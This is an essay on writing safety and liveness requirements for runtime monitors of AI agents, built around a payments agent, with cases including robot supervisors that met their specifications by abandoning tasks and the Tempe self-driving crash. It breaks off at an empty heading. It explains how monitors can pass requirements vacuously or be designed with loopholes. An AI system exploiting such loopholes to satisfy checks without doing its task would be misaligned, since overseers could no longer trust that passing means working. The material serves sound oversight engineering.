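# Safety and liveness requirements for runtime monitors of AI systems

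## What runtime monitors do, and what safety and liveness mean

A runtime monitor observes a running system and gives a verdict on it, and some monitors can also act on the system. Engineers built runtime monitors long before AI agents existed. A watchdog timer, for example, restarts a controller that has stopped responding. Computer scientists later developed runtime verification, in which a tool checks a running program's behaviour against a written specification. This method suits AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, because a monitor doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) makes this case for agents that carry out business tasks. Their inner workings may be unknown or inaccessible, but a monitor can still check a record of what they do.

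People who depend on a runtime monitor want it to leave healthy work alone, and to catch problems and help fix them. The first requirement is easy to write down, but a monitor that never does anything satisfies it perfectly. *Safety* and *liveness*, two terms from the theory of concurrent programs, help to state what else a monitor must do.

### A payments agent and its monitor

Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 payments a day to a company's suppliers. About 20 of them, or one in 500, go wrong because the supplier's bank details on file are wrong. Each payment becomes final after 30 minutes, and the company can cancel it until then. If payments come evenly round the clock, about 208 are pending at any moment, and on average fewer than one of those is faulty.

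The figures are illustrative, but the situation is realistic. Smith, in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, describes a pilot in which AI agents start and complete invoice payments between businesses without human authentication. Other firms keep a final check before payments are released. An agent from the software company Coupa prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, but a person or a separate system had to approve their release, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*.

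Wrong bank details are an old problem in this trade. PYMNTS's *Why Bad Bank Account Data Still Breaks B2B Payments* (2026) lists incorrect account numbers, outdated supplier records and closed accounts among the causes, and adds that faster settlement leaves less time to catch them. Sometimes the cause is fraud. PYMNTS's *Baltimore Loses Over $803,000 to Fraud Involving Vendor Payments* reports that a fraudster got into a supplier's account on Baltimore's procurement platform, replaced the bank details and received two payments.

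The monitor for the payments agent receives an event whenever an invoice arrives, someone changes a bank record, the agent issues a payment or a payment becomes final. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The monitor adds each event to the record of earlier events and checks every requirement against that record. If a requirement is violated, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back its work or passes the case to a person. If the record does not yet settle whether a requirement is met, the monitor adds one to a counter and continues.

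A monitor's inputs limit what it can find. Ferrando (2026) proves in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that if two histories look identical to a monitor but call for different answers, no monitor with the same inputs can be right about both. For example, the payments agent pays exactly the account on file in all 20 faulty payments, so a monitor that compares the payment with the stored record always finds a match. The monitor needs information from outside the record, such as the supplier's own confirmation or the account holder's name from the bank.

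After reaching a verdict, the monitor might raise an alarm, hold a payment, pause the agent, correct the bank record, or let the agent resume. All of these except the alarm are *interventions*, actions a monitor takes on the system it watches. Which of them are possible depends on where engineers install the monitor. Ferrando distinguishes events that a monitor only receives from operations that wait for its decision. A monitor that has only a copy of the payment log can alert someone but cannot hold a payment. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, gives its payments agent several controls that make operations wait for a decision. The system holds ambiguous payments for reconciliation, requires new approval if the payment details change, and blocks new payments if a required control fails. The accounts staff rely on such controls because they no longer check each payment by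 hand, and the suppliers rely on them too, mostly without knowing it.

### Traces, safety and liveness

A *trace* is the sequence of states or events that a system produces as it runs. In the theory, traces are infinite, which fits a system with no planned end, such as a payments service, reasonably well. For a program that stops, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) repeats the last state forever. A *property* is the set of traces in which the system behaves as required, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set.

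In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) sorted properties into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. One of Lamport's examples of safety is that a program, given correct input, never stops with a wrong answer. A program that runs forever without giving an answer has that property, so one also wants the liveness property that the program stops.

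Alpern and Schneider gave liveness its formal definition and set it beside one for safety. Read ∀ as "for every", ∃ as "there is", ∈ and ∉ as "is in" and "is not in", and ⇒ as "implies". Then P is a safety property if every infinite trace σ meets this condition:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ, and β for an infinite continuation. If a trace breaks the property, it does so by some finite point, and no continuation can undo the violation. "No payment to a wrong account becomes final" is a safety property of the payments agent. The violation occurs when the 30 minutes run out.

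Recovering the money does not mend the violation, because the trace still contains a wrong final payment. Baltimore recovered one of its two payments, worth over $721,000, but not the other, worth over $803,000, and both violate the property. A company that is satisfied as long as it gets its money back wants a different property, "every wrong payment is eventually reversed", which is a liveness property.

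Whether an agent has violated a rule also depends on which event the rule covers. If the monitor cancels a wrong payment in minute 12, the agent has not violated a rule about final payments, but it has violated the rule "never issue a payment to a wrong account". Ferrando points out that when a rule forbids attempts, even a blocked attempt violates it, so the monitor keeps reporting a violation. If the policy is to block on every violation, the monitor then rejects all later requests, including valid ones.

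For liveness, the condition applies to every finite trace α:

∃β: αβ ∈ P

A liveness property can still be satisfied by some continuation, whatever has happened so far. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is a liveness property. An invoice that has been unpaid for five years does not violate it, because the agent might pay tomorrow. Adding a deadline, such as "within 30 days", turns the requirement into a safety property, because an invoice that is still unpaid on day 31 is an identifiable violation.

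Neither formal definition mentions harm. In ordinary engineering usage, by contrast, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. Under the formal definition, "No payment reference is longer than 18 characters" is a safety property, although a longer reference harms nobody. An agent that never pays a small supplier may bankrupt it while violating only a liveness property. Security rules can also be safety properties. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) counts unauthorised actions among the "bad things" that a formal safety property can rule out.

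### Three symbols

Specifications often express such properties in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Monitor requirements need little of it. The symbol □ means "always", that is, now and at every later moment. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", now or at some later moment. The third symbol is the ⇒ already used above. With these, the safety property about wrong accounts becomes

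□(final ⇒ right account)

and the liveness property about invoices becomes

□(invoice ⇒ ◇paid)

which reads: at every moment, if a valid invoice arrives, then at that moment or later the agent pays it. The formula demands nothing at moments when no invoice arrives.

Each invoice needs its own copy of the formula, because otherwise one payment would count as settling every earlier invoice. Ferrando tested a monitor that was supposed to let an agent send an incident report only after approval for that incident. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the events, the monitor allowed a report on one incident based on an approval for another.

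*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a formula of the same shape as the invoice one, with requests and acknowledgements, to show a limit of monitoring. It considers three possible answers after a finite part of a trace: true whatever follows, false whatever follows, or undecided. After any finite record of invoices and payments, the invoice formula can still turn out false, if another invoice arrives and the agent never pays again, or true, if the agent pays everything outstanding and no more invoices come. The answer is therefore always undecided, and a monitor that reports only settled answers never reports anything. For the rule about wrong accounts, a monitor with the right information can report a violation as soon as it occurs, although it can never certify that none will follow.

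### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider used topology to prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a trace satisfies the original property exactly when it satisfies both parts.

Let P be the property. The safety part S contains every trace that never reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy P. S is a safety property because once a trace reaches such a point, no continuation can bring it back into S. The liveness part L contains every trace in P and every trace outside S, so a trace in both S and L must be in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation falls outside S and is therefore in L. Amjad and colleagues proved the same theorem in a different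 way and checked their proof by computer.

The theorem guarantees that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, but the split may not be unique or useful. Alpern and Schneider also show that if a system has more than one possible state, any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, so the fact that a requirement is a liveness property is no evidence that it is worth having.

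Suppose the company requires the payments agent to pay every valid invoice once, to the right account. The safety part of this requirement is that the agent never pays an invoice twice or pays a wrong account. The liveness part is that for every valid invoice, money eventually reaches the right account. The company needs both parts, because an agent could satisfy the safety part by paying nobody, and the liveness part by paying each invoice to several accounts, including the right one.

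If a monitor gets one of the 20 faulty payments cancelled within the 30 minutes, it preserves the safety part. But the supplier still has no money, and the company fails on the liveness part unless someone corrects the bank record and pays again.

### Requirements on the agent and requirements on the monitor

All the properties above constrain the agent. The monitor produces a trace as well, made up of its verdicts and interventions, and it needs separate requirements. Both kinds of property occur at both levels:

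| | On the agent | On the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property | No payment to a wrong account becomes final | The monitor never holds a payment to a right account |
| Liveness property | The agent eventually pays every valid invoice | If a bank record stays wrong, the monitor eventually raises an alarm |

A *prohibition* specifies only when the monitor must not act, and an *obligation* specifies when it must act. These terms do not correspond exactly to safety and liveness. For example, "raise an alarm within ten minutes" is an obligation, but its deadline makes it a safety property.

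The levels are easy to confuse because the specification that engineers load into a monitor usually contains only requirements on the agent. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agents, expresses the agent's instructions as safety properties, for example that an action may occur only after a certain check. *Agentproof* (2026) tested 15 practical policies for agents and found that all of them could be expressed in the safety part of temporal logic. Oversight may still need liveness, because 15 policies are a small sample and, more importantly, they only cover what the agent may do. They don't specify whether the monitor must react when the agent breaks one.

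*Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (2025) sets three requirements for monitors that detect deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. Every deadlock a monitor reports must be real, the monitor must be able to report every possible deadlock, and its presence must not improperly change the system's behaviour. Much of this also applies to payments, but a monitor that holds payments does change the system's behaviour, so the third requirement can cover only healthy payments. Reporting every fault is roughly what theorists require of a *detector*. None of the three requirements covers repair, which is the job of a *corrector*.

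An experiment by Ferrando shows that monitors can differ in how well they enforce the same requirements on an agent. Ferrando kept the requirements fixed and varied the monitors in a scripted incident-response workflow with 34 tool-use requests, 6 of them unsafe. All 6 unsafe requests got through with no monitor, 2 got through with either of two monitors alone, and none got through with both. No configuration, including the one without a monitor, blocked a safe request.

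## Checking whether a monitor that does nothing would pass

A natural first requirement for the payments monitor is that it must leave healthy payments alone. In temporal logic this becomes

□(intervene ⇒ fault)

which reads: at every moment, if the monitor intervenes, a fault is present. The inactive monitor, which never raises an alarm and never intervenes, satisfies this formula in every environment. The proof is short. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. For the inactive monitor, "the monitor intervenes" is never true, so the whole statement is true at every moment, and □ demands nothing more.

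The proof does not depend on the agent, the suppliers or the number of faults. If all 10,000 of a day's payments had wrong bank details, instead of 20, the inactive monitor would still comply. Its false-alarm rate would be zero, which would be hard for a working monitor to match.

### Prohibitions and obligations

The same argument applies to every prohibition. A monitor can break rules such as "hold no more than 50 payments a day" or "never change a bank record on the strength of an email" only by doing something, so adding more of them does not stop an inactive monitor from passing. Tightening them makes the problem slightly worse, because they become harder for a working monitor to follow, while an inactive one still complies perfectly.

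The documentation for P, a language for modelling distributed systems, warns that a model that drops every request and does nothing satisfies any specification that only defines what counts as a correct response. In its example of a bank server, one specification requires every balance the server sends to be correct. A server that sends nothing meets this specification, so a second one requires the server to eventually respond to every withdrawal request. The documentation advises always writing both safety and liveness specifications.

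The advice is sound, but the distinction between safety and liveness does not quite separate the requirements that the inactive monitor meets from those it breaks. "An alarm follows every fault within ten minutes" is a safety property because of its deadline, yet the inactive monitor violates it ten minutes after the first fault. Conversely, "the monitor eventually releases every payment it holds" is a liveness property, and the inactive monitor satisfies it by holding nothing. All four combinations occur:

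| | The inactive monitor complies | The inactive monitor fails once a fault occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property | Never hold a healthy payment | Raise an alarm within ten minutes of every fault |
| Liveness property | Eventually release every held payment | Eventually raise an alarm after every fault |

A monitor that does nothing violates no prohibition on its actions, so only an obligation can exclude it. The obligation must have a trigger that can occur while the monitor is idle, such as a fault. A requirement to release held payments would not exclude the inactive monitor, because that requirement applies only after the monitor has held a payment.

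### A monitor that flags everything

Obligations have their own trivial solution. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) covers networks of computer processes that may crash. Each process has a failure detector, which lists the other processes it suspects of having crashed. One condition, strong completeness, is that every process that crashes ends up permanently on the list of every process that keeps running. A detector that makes every process permanently suspect all the others meets this condition, but Chandra and Toueg observe that it is useless, because its lists would be the same whether or not anything had crashed. They therefore add a second condition, accuracy, which limits wrong suspicions.

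A payments monitor that raises an alarm about all 10,000 payments likewise catches all 20 faulty ones. The chance that a given payment is faulty is one in 500 both before and after the alarm, so the accounts staff learn nothing from it. This monitor passes if detection is the only requirement, just as the inactive monitor passes if the only requirement is a prohibition.

### Four trivial monitors

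A drafter can look for such gaps by checking whether the draft requirements would accept any of four deliberately bad monitors, which are enough to expose most gaps. The first never acts. The second holds every payment forever and raises an alarm each time. The third raises correct alarms but repairs nothing. The fourth permanently stops the agent at the first real fault.

Suppose the draft has these clauses:

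- *No wrongful intervention:* the monitor intervenes only when a fault is present.
- *Detection:* for every faulty payment, the monitor raises an alarm before the payment becomes final.
- *Restoration:* after every faulty payment, the bank record becomes correct and the supplier gets the money.
- *Resumption:* after every hold or stop, healthy payments go through again.

Strictly speaking, resumption is part of restoration, but it has its own clause because a monitor can repair a fault and still leave the agent switched off.

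| Monitor | No wrongful intervention | Detection | Restoration | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | Passes: it never intervenes | Fails: 20 faults a day, no alarms | Fails: the records stay wrong | Passes emptily: there is no hold or stop to end |
| Holds everything for ever | Fails: it holds 9,980 healthy payments a day | Passes: the alarms cover every payment, so they cover the faulty ones | Fails: no supplier gets any money | Fails: no hold ever ends |
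| Raises correct alarms, repairs nothing | Passes: an alarm is not an intervention | Passes: 20 faults, 20 alarms | Fails: the records stay wrong | Passes emptily: there is no hold or stop to end |
| Stops the agent for good at the first real fault | Passes: a fault is present when it stops the agent | Passes: one fault, one alarm, and no later payments to go wrong | Fails: the record stays wrong and the supplier unpaid | Fails: the agent never works again |

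The monitor that permanently stops the agent gets misleadingly good scores. With one fault in every 500 payments, it would stop the agent after about 72 minutes on average. Roughly 9,500 of the first day's payments would not go out, nor would any on later days. Yet its false-alarm rate and miss rate are both zero, because its only intervention was justified and it missed no fault. Rewriting the prohibition to cover the whole stop ("while the agent is stopped, a fault must be present") doesn't help either, because nobody has corrected the bank record and the fault is still present.

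None of the four passes the restoration clause, but that clause is not enough by itself. A monitor could satisfy it by holding every payment until someone had telephoned the supplier. This would repair all 20 faults but require 9,980 unnecessary calls a day.

The drafter can test whether a clause is needed by deleting it and looking for a bad monitor that passes the rest. Without the restoration clause, the monitor that only raises alarms would pass. Without the resumption clause, a monitor would pass if it stopped the agent, had staff repair the fault and pay the supplier by hand, and then left the agent off. Without the detection clause, a monitor would pass if it repaired each record silently, so that the company never learned that a fraudster was altering its records. Without the ban on wrongful intervention, a monitor would pass even if it intervened wrongly and the company got the telephone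 calls.

### Tying restoration to the fault

It is tempting to write the clauses as a sequence, in which the monitor detects a fault and the system then recovers. "After each detection, restore" becomes

□(alarm ⇒ ◇restored)

A monitor that never detects anything passes, because it never triggers this obligation. More generally, the obligation gets easier to satisfy as detection gets worse. A monitor that detects 2 of the 20 faults has to see to only 2 repairs to report that repair followed detection in 100% of cases, even though 18 suppliers are still unpaid.

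The remedy is to start from the fault, with a separate copy of the formula for each faulty payment:

□(fault ⇒ ◇restored)

The sequence would also work in principle if the draft contained a strict detection clause, because if every fault leads to an alarm and every alarm leads to restoration, every fault leads to restoration. But a practical detection clause may well allow some misses. If it allows the monitor to miss one fault in ten, the sequence also lets the company leave one fault in ten unrepaired, perhaps without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. If restoration is tied to the fault instead of the alarm, the company still has to find the missed faults some other way, such as through complaints from suppliers.

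The definition of "fault" can cause the same problem. If the payment log marks a payment as faulty only when the monitor flags it, the inactive monitor produces a log without faults and passes both the detection and restoration requirements. The definition has to not depend on the monitor. For example, a payment is faulty if the receiving account does not belong to the supplier, whether or not anyone has noticed.

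### Automatic vacuity checks

Engineers who verify hardware and software call this kind of emptiness *vacuity*, and have tools that check for it. A model checker determines whether every possible run of a system model satisfies a formula. If a run doesn't, the checker prints it as a counterexample, but it gives no comparable evidence for a pass. For example, a model in which no request ever arrives satisfies "an acknowledgement follows every request", even if the component that sends acknowledgements is broken.

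The simplest vacuity check runs the model checker again to find out whether the "if" part can ever come true. For the requirement at the start of this section, the second formula is

□¬intervene

where ¬ means "not". If this formula holds as well, the monitor never intervenes and the original pass was vacuous. More general checks replace another part of the formula with something stricter and see whether it still passes. Suppose □(fault ⇒ ◇alarm) holds, and still holds when an engineer replaces "◇alarm" with "false". Then the model contains no faults, and the pass is no evidence that the monitor can raise an alarm.

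Some vacuous passes are harmless. In the table above, the monitor that only raises alarms passes the resumption clause vacuously, which doesn't matter because it never stops anything. *Vacuity in practice* notes that users of model checkers have dismissed some of the vacuities found in real projects, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check, so an engineer may wait a long time for an unimportant warning. *Temporal antecedent failure* proposes a narrower definition, which extends the simple check on the "if" part to temporal logic. It reports that this kind of vacuity has always pointed to a real problem and is easy to detect.

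A vacuity check on a finished monitor can also miss a weak requirement. Suppose the company's present monitor does intervene, but only when there is a fault. It satisfies □(intervene ⇒ fault) non-vacuously, so the check gives no warning, even though a replacement that never intervenes would satisfy the formula too. To test the requirement itself, the drafter should replace the real monitor in the model with each of the trivial monitors and see which formulas they satisfy.

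### Robot supervisors that stopped trying

An obligation that looks demanding can still have a loophole. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found one when they generated supervisors for robots automatically. In their work, a supervisor is software that chooses the robot's next action, such as moving or grabbing an item, and then receives a report of whether it succeeded. A synthesis tool builds the supervisor from a specification, which lists assumptions about the environment and the guarantees that the supervisor must meet if those assumptions hold.

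The researchers wanted supervisors that finish their tasks. No supervisor can guarantee this if every action might fail forever, so the specification has to allow for failure. They compared two ways of doing so.

Their *Fair-Outcome* version puts the allowance into the assumptions: if the robot keeps attempting an action, the action eventually succeeds. In one variant, a memory flag called "pending" switches on when the supervisor starts an action and switches off only after the action succeeds. The assumption is then

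□◇(pending ⇒ success at the next step)

where □◇ means "again and again, without end". If this holds, the supervisor must reach its goal. The *System-Goal* version makes no such assumption and weakens the guarantee instead:

□◇(the goal is reached, or an attempt fails)

Fair-Outcome can let a supervisor give up after one failed move, although it looks like the stricter of the two because it doesn't count failed attempts as progress. The environment can report success only for an action that the supervisor has started. If a move fails once and the supervisor never tries to move again, the flag stays on forever and no success can follow. This makes the assumption false, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal. It must still meet its safety guarantees, but abandoning the task need not violate any of them.

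This happened in a simulated household where the robot had to carry butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. One generated supervisor could enter a three-state loop with no exit, in which it kept trying to put an item down and never again tried to move. Conner and colleagues ran the Fair-Outcome variant with memory on this task 44 times, varying how they encoded the specification and ordered its variables. All 44 supervisors satisfied their specifications, but each contained a trap from which it could not reach the goal. The same kind of trap appeared when the researchers added doors to the household and in their model of a quadcopter, but not in two smaller examples, a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle.

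Without the memory flag, the assumption ruled out almost nothing, because it covered only steps at which the robot was attempting an action. In the household, the supervisor had to log each failed move before trying again, and it attempted no move while logging. The environment could therefore make every move fail and still satisfy the assumption at each logging step. The synthesis tool reported that no supervisor could guarantee the delivery.

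The researchers also tried to repair this by keeping the flag and adding a guarantee that the supervisor would keep retrying pending actions. The trap remained, because both guarantees lapsed as soon as the assumption failed. A possible alternative is a firm rule on retries that does not depend on that assumption and includes an explicit way to give up.

Every System-Goal supervisor that the researchers turned into a working controller passed their check for traps. This is good evidence for the formulation, but it doesn't show that the robot always finishes. The System-Goal guarantee holds even if failures never end, and the check shows only that the goal remains reachable, not that the supervisor will reach it.

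A restoration clause for payments can have the same flaw if it requires the monitor to correct the bank record once the supplier has confirmed its details. The supplier won't confirm them until someone asks, so a monitor can satisfy the clause by never asking. The clause should require the monitor to ask within a set time after the fault, and to pass the case to a person if no answer arrives.

### Braking held back: the Tempe crash

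On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The one operator on board was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash describes an emergency system designed to avoid wrongful interventions.

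The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking more abruptly than a set limit allowed. When it recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, during which the software was to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was to take control. Uber said it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The concern was legitimate, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times over the preceding 18 months. But the software did not alert the operator when the second began.

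If the danger remained after the delay, the response depended on whether braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked to the limit. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds from impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 44.3 | Radar first detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
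| −5.2 to −2.5 | about 45 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| −1.5 | 43.8 | The software sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| −1.2 | 43.2 | The software places a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognises an emergency; braking suppression begins |
| −0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
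| −0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| +0.7 | 37 | The operator brakes |

Most of the available time was lost before the suppression began. Each time the software changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so for 4.4 seconds it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The suppression then used up one second of the remaining 1.2. During that second the emergency system behaved like the inactive monitor. It could not brake wrongly because it did not brake at all, and it raised no alarm about the danger.

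The design made the operator responsible for acting, but the operator was looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. An immediate alert would have carried none of the risk of sudden braking, though with 1.2 seconds left it might not have saved the pedestrian. The stronger objection is that the rule "Brake hard if that can prevent the collision" doesn't require braking in the worst emergencies, when a collision is unavoidable but braking could still reduce its speed. By a rough calculation, if the system had braked as hard as its own limit allowed as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had responded at once, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph instead of 39.

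The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but the car was designed to switch it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and ideal sensors. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed below 10 mph.

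The NTSB blamed the crash only partly on the braking design. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking whether the remaining one was paying attention. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that the car brakes to the allowed maximum even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

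## Writing the fault-detection requirement

A detection requirement depends on how it defines the fault. For the payments monitor, a workable definition is that a supplier's stored bank account differs from the verified one. "Verified" must mean the account the real supplier would confirm if asked, even if no one has asked, so that the definition does not depend on the monitor.

This definition describes a state, which is either present or absent at any moment, rather than an event such as "someone enters a wrong account number". A monitor that misses the event can still find the wrong record an hour later. A record can also become wrong without any event in the company's own systems, for example when a supplier closes its account and moves to another bank.

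Drafters lose little by writing the requirement in terms of states. *Detectors and Correctors* (Arora and Kulkarni, 1998) shows that, for the specifications it considers, whether a program's next step would break a safety property depends only on the program's current state. If a requirement depends on the past, as "never pay an invoice twice" does, the drafter can add the relevant history to the state, in this case a list of paid invoices.

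### Listing the faults assumed

No monitor detects everything that can go wrong, so the requirement should also list the faults it covers. Arora and Kulkarni treat a fault as an action that changes the system's variables, just as the program's own actions do, and a *fault class* as a set of such actions. The faults may be permanent, transient or intermittent, and the program may or may not be able to observe them. For the payments agent, a first list might look like this:

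| Fault | What changes | Is the stored account wrong afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk mistypes an account number | The stored account | Yes, until someone corrects it |
| A supplier moves to another bank | The verified account | Yes, although nobody touched the record |
| A fraudster replaces the details and later puts them back | The stored account, twice | Yes, but only for a while |
| The agent pays from an old copy of a record that staff have since corrected | The payment | No |
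| The agent stops work halfway through the day | Nothing in the records | No |

The last two rows fall outside the definition, so a monitor could ignore them and still comply. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls the use of an old copy *stale generation*. An agent reads a value, spends seconds or minutes composing its next action, and then acts on the value even though someone has since changed it. Khan's example is an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and books a flight for that day after the traveller has moved the trip to 21 June. To cover this fault, the company needs a second condition, about payments instead of records.

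Published lists of agent faults can help a drafter find such gaps, but they are also incomplete. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups agent failures into reasoning, control flow and action, and its control-flow group includes stopping too early, as in the last row. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 software projects into 34 types. The most common root cause, at 28%, was data that didn't match the format another component expected. Of the developers surveyed, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had met. However, the sample came from closed bug reports and accepted code changes, so it contains only faults that somebody noticed. Khan adds that such lists largely omit faults in shared data because current agent benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data.

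Arora and Kulkarni also assume that only finitely many faults occur in a run, because in general no system can guarantee progress if faults never stop. Taken literally, this rules out a company that has 20 faults a day forever, but they say that in practice faults need only stop for long enough for the system to make progress. If each supplier's record has its own copy of the requirement, faults in other records don't matter unless they overload the monitor. A fraudster who rewrote one record every few seconds could still defeat a check that takes a minute.

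### Three conditions for a detector

Let X be the condition to detect, here that a given supplier's stored account is wrong, and let Z be the monitor's signal for that supplier. Arora and Kulkarni call a component a detector of X if it meets three conditions. In symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ○ for "at the next step", they are:

- *Safeness:* □(Z ⇒ X). Whenever the signal is on, the account is wrong.
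- *Progress:* □(X ⇒ ◇(Z ∨ ¬X)). If the account is wrong, then sooner or later the signal comes on or the account stops being wrong.
- *Stability:* □(Z ⇒ ○(Z ∨ ¬X)). Once on, the signal stays on until the account is no longer wrong.

If the requirement left out safeness, the monitor could meet it by keeping the signal on for every supplier, like the failure detector that suspects everyone. The monitor could meet a requirement without progress by keeping the signal off forever.

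Without stability, a monitor could satisfy progress by signalling for one second every hour while the account stayed wrong. A single one-second signal would not be enough, because progress applies at every moment, including those after the signal ends. If the payment software checks the signal only once per payment, just before the payment becomes final, it could find the signal off every time. All 20 faulty payments would then go through, even though the monitor had signalled each fault. Stability lets other components check the signal on their own schedules.

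Safeness requires the signal to turn off in the same step that X becomes false, such as when a clerk corrects the record. A real monitor takes time to detect the correction, so a practical requirement should allow some time to clear alarms. It should also allow some false alarms, since a bank's name check may reject a correct account because the supplier trades under another name.

A detector can also watch for a good condition. In Arora and Kulkarni's example, a program reads a value from memory only after a detector has signalled that the value is there. The program may wait for ever, but it never returns a wrong value. Similarly, a company could release a payment only after a detector signals that the account is verified. If the detector failed and went silent, all payments would stop and the company would notice within the hour. If payments instead went out unless the detector raised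 an alarm, the same failure would let every payment through and nobody would notice.

Faults can also affect the monitor itself, for example by corrupting its list of verified accounts. Arora and Kulkarni distinguish several degrees of tolerance. A *masking* tolerant detector meets all three conditions even when faults occur. A *fail-safe* tolerant detector then has to meet only the safety conditions, safeness and stability, and not progress, so it may never signal again after the first fault. In this sense of the term, a contract that says "The monitor shall be fail-safe" permits a monitor that is inactive when the company needs it.

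### Faults that end by themselves

The "∨ ¬X" in the progress condition means that the monitor need not signal a fault that disappears before the signal comes on. Arora and Kulkarni included it because they wanted X to be able to mean that something bad has happened, which another component should then correct. For example, if a clerk notices a typing error and fixes it within a minute, an alarm about it would be pointless.

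The excuse is acceptable if the fault did no harm while it lasted and nobody needs to know about it. This may be true of a wrong record for a supplier with no payments due that week. It is not true of a fraudster's change to the account details, even if the fraudster restores the old details after collecting the money. The account is then correct again, so a monitor that never raised an alarm has still met the progress condition.

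The choice of X can make this much worse. Suppose X for the payments monitor is "a pending payment is going to a wrong account". This condition becomes false after 30 minutes, when the payment becomes final, so a monitor could miss all 20 faulty payments a day and still meet the requirement. A better condition is "a payment has gone to a wrong account and the money has not come back", which stays true until someone gets the money back. It also covers the agent that pays from an old copy of a record.

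Where the company must learn of every case, the condition should never end at all: "this supplier's record was wrong when a payment went out". Once true, it stays true, so the excuse never applies and progress becomes

□(X ⇒ ◇Z)

Stability then keeps the signal on forever, which suits a log entry but not an alarm that holds payments. The company may therefore want both conditions, the permanent one for its records and the other to control the holds.

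### Completeness and accuracy

Arora and Kulkarni's conditions describe one detector and one signal. The failure detectors of Chandra and Toueg may disagree with one another and make mistakes. A process is *correct* if it never crashes. Completeness has two versions, of which the strong one has already appeared:

- *Strong completeness:* in the end, every correct process permanently suspects every process that crashes.
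- *Weak completeness:* in the end, at least one correct process permanently suspects each process that crashes.

Accuracy has four versions:

- *Strong accuracy:* no process is suspected before it crashes.
- *Weak accuracy:* at least one correct process is never suspected.
- *Eventual strong accuracy:* after some time, no correct process suspects another correct process.
- *Eventual weak accuracy:* after some time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

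Each pairing defines a class of failure detectors. Chandra and Toueg give names to six of the eight and only letters to the other two:

| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually Perfect (◇P) | Eventually Strong (◇S) |
| Weak completeness | Q | Weak (W) | ◇Q | Eventually Weak (◇W) |

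The two rows are equivalent. Each process can regularly send its list of suspects to all the others. A process that receives a list adds those suspects to its own and removes the sender, which is evidently still running. If even one correct process permanently suspects a crashed process, all correct processes soon do. Chandra and Toueg prove that this exchange turns weak completeness into strong completeness without weakening any of the four kinds of accuracy.

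A company with several payment monitors can pool their alarms in the same way. One monitor might compare names with the bank, while another asks suppliers to confirm changes. If at least one monitor catches each fault, the pooled alarms catch all of them. Ferrando's two monitors complemented each other in this way, since the content monitor could not detect a missing or outdated approval, and the other could not detect a report whose content contradicted its label. But pooling also combines the monitors' false alarms. In the network, a message from a wrongly suspected process clears it. A payments company needs something equivalent, such as a supplier's confirmation that overrides the other alarms.

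### Why accuracy is often only "eventual"

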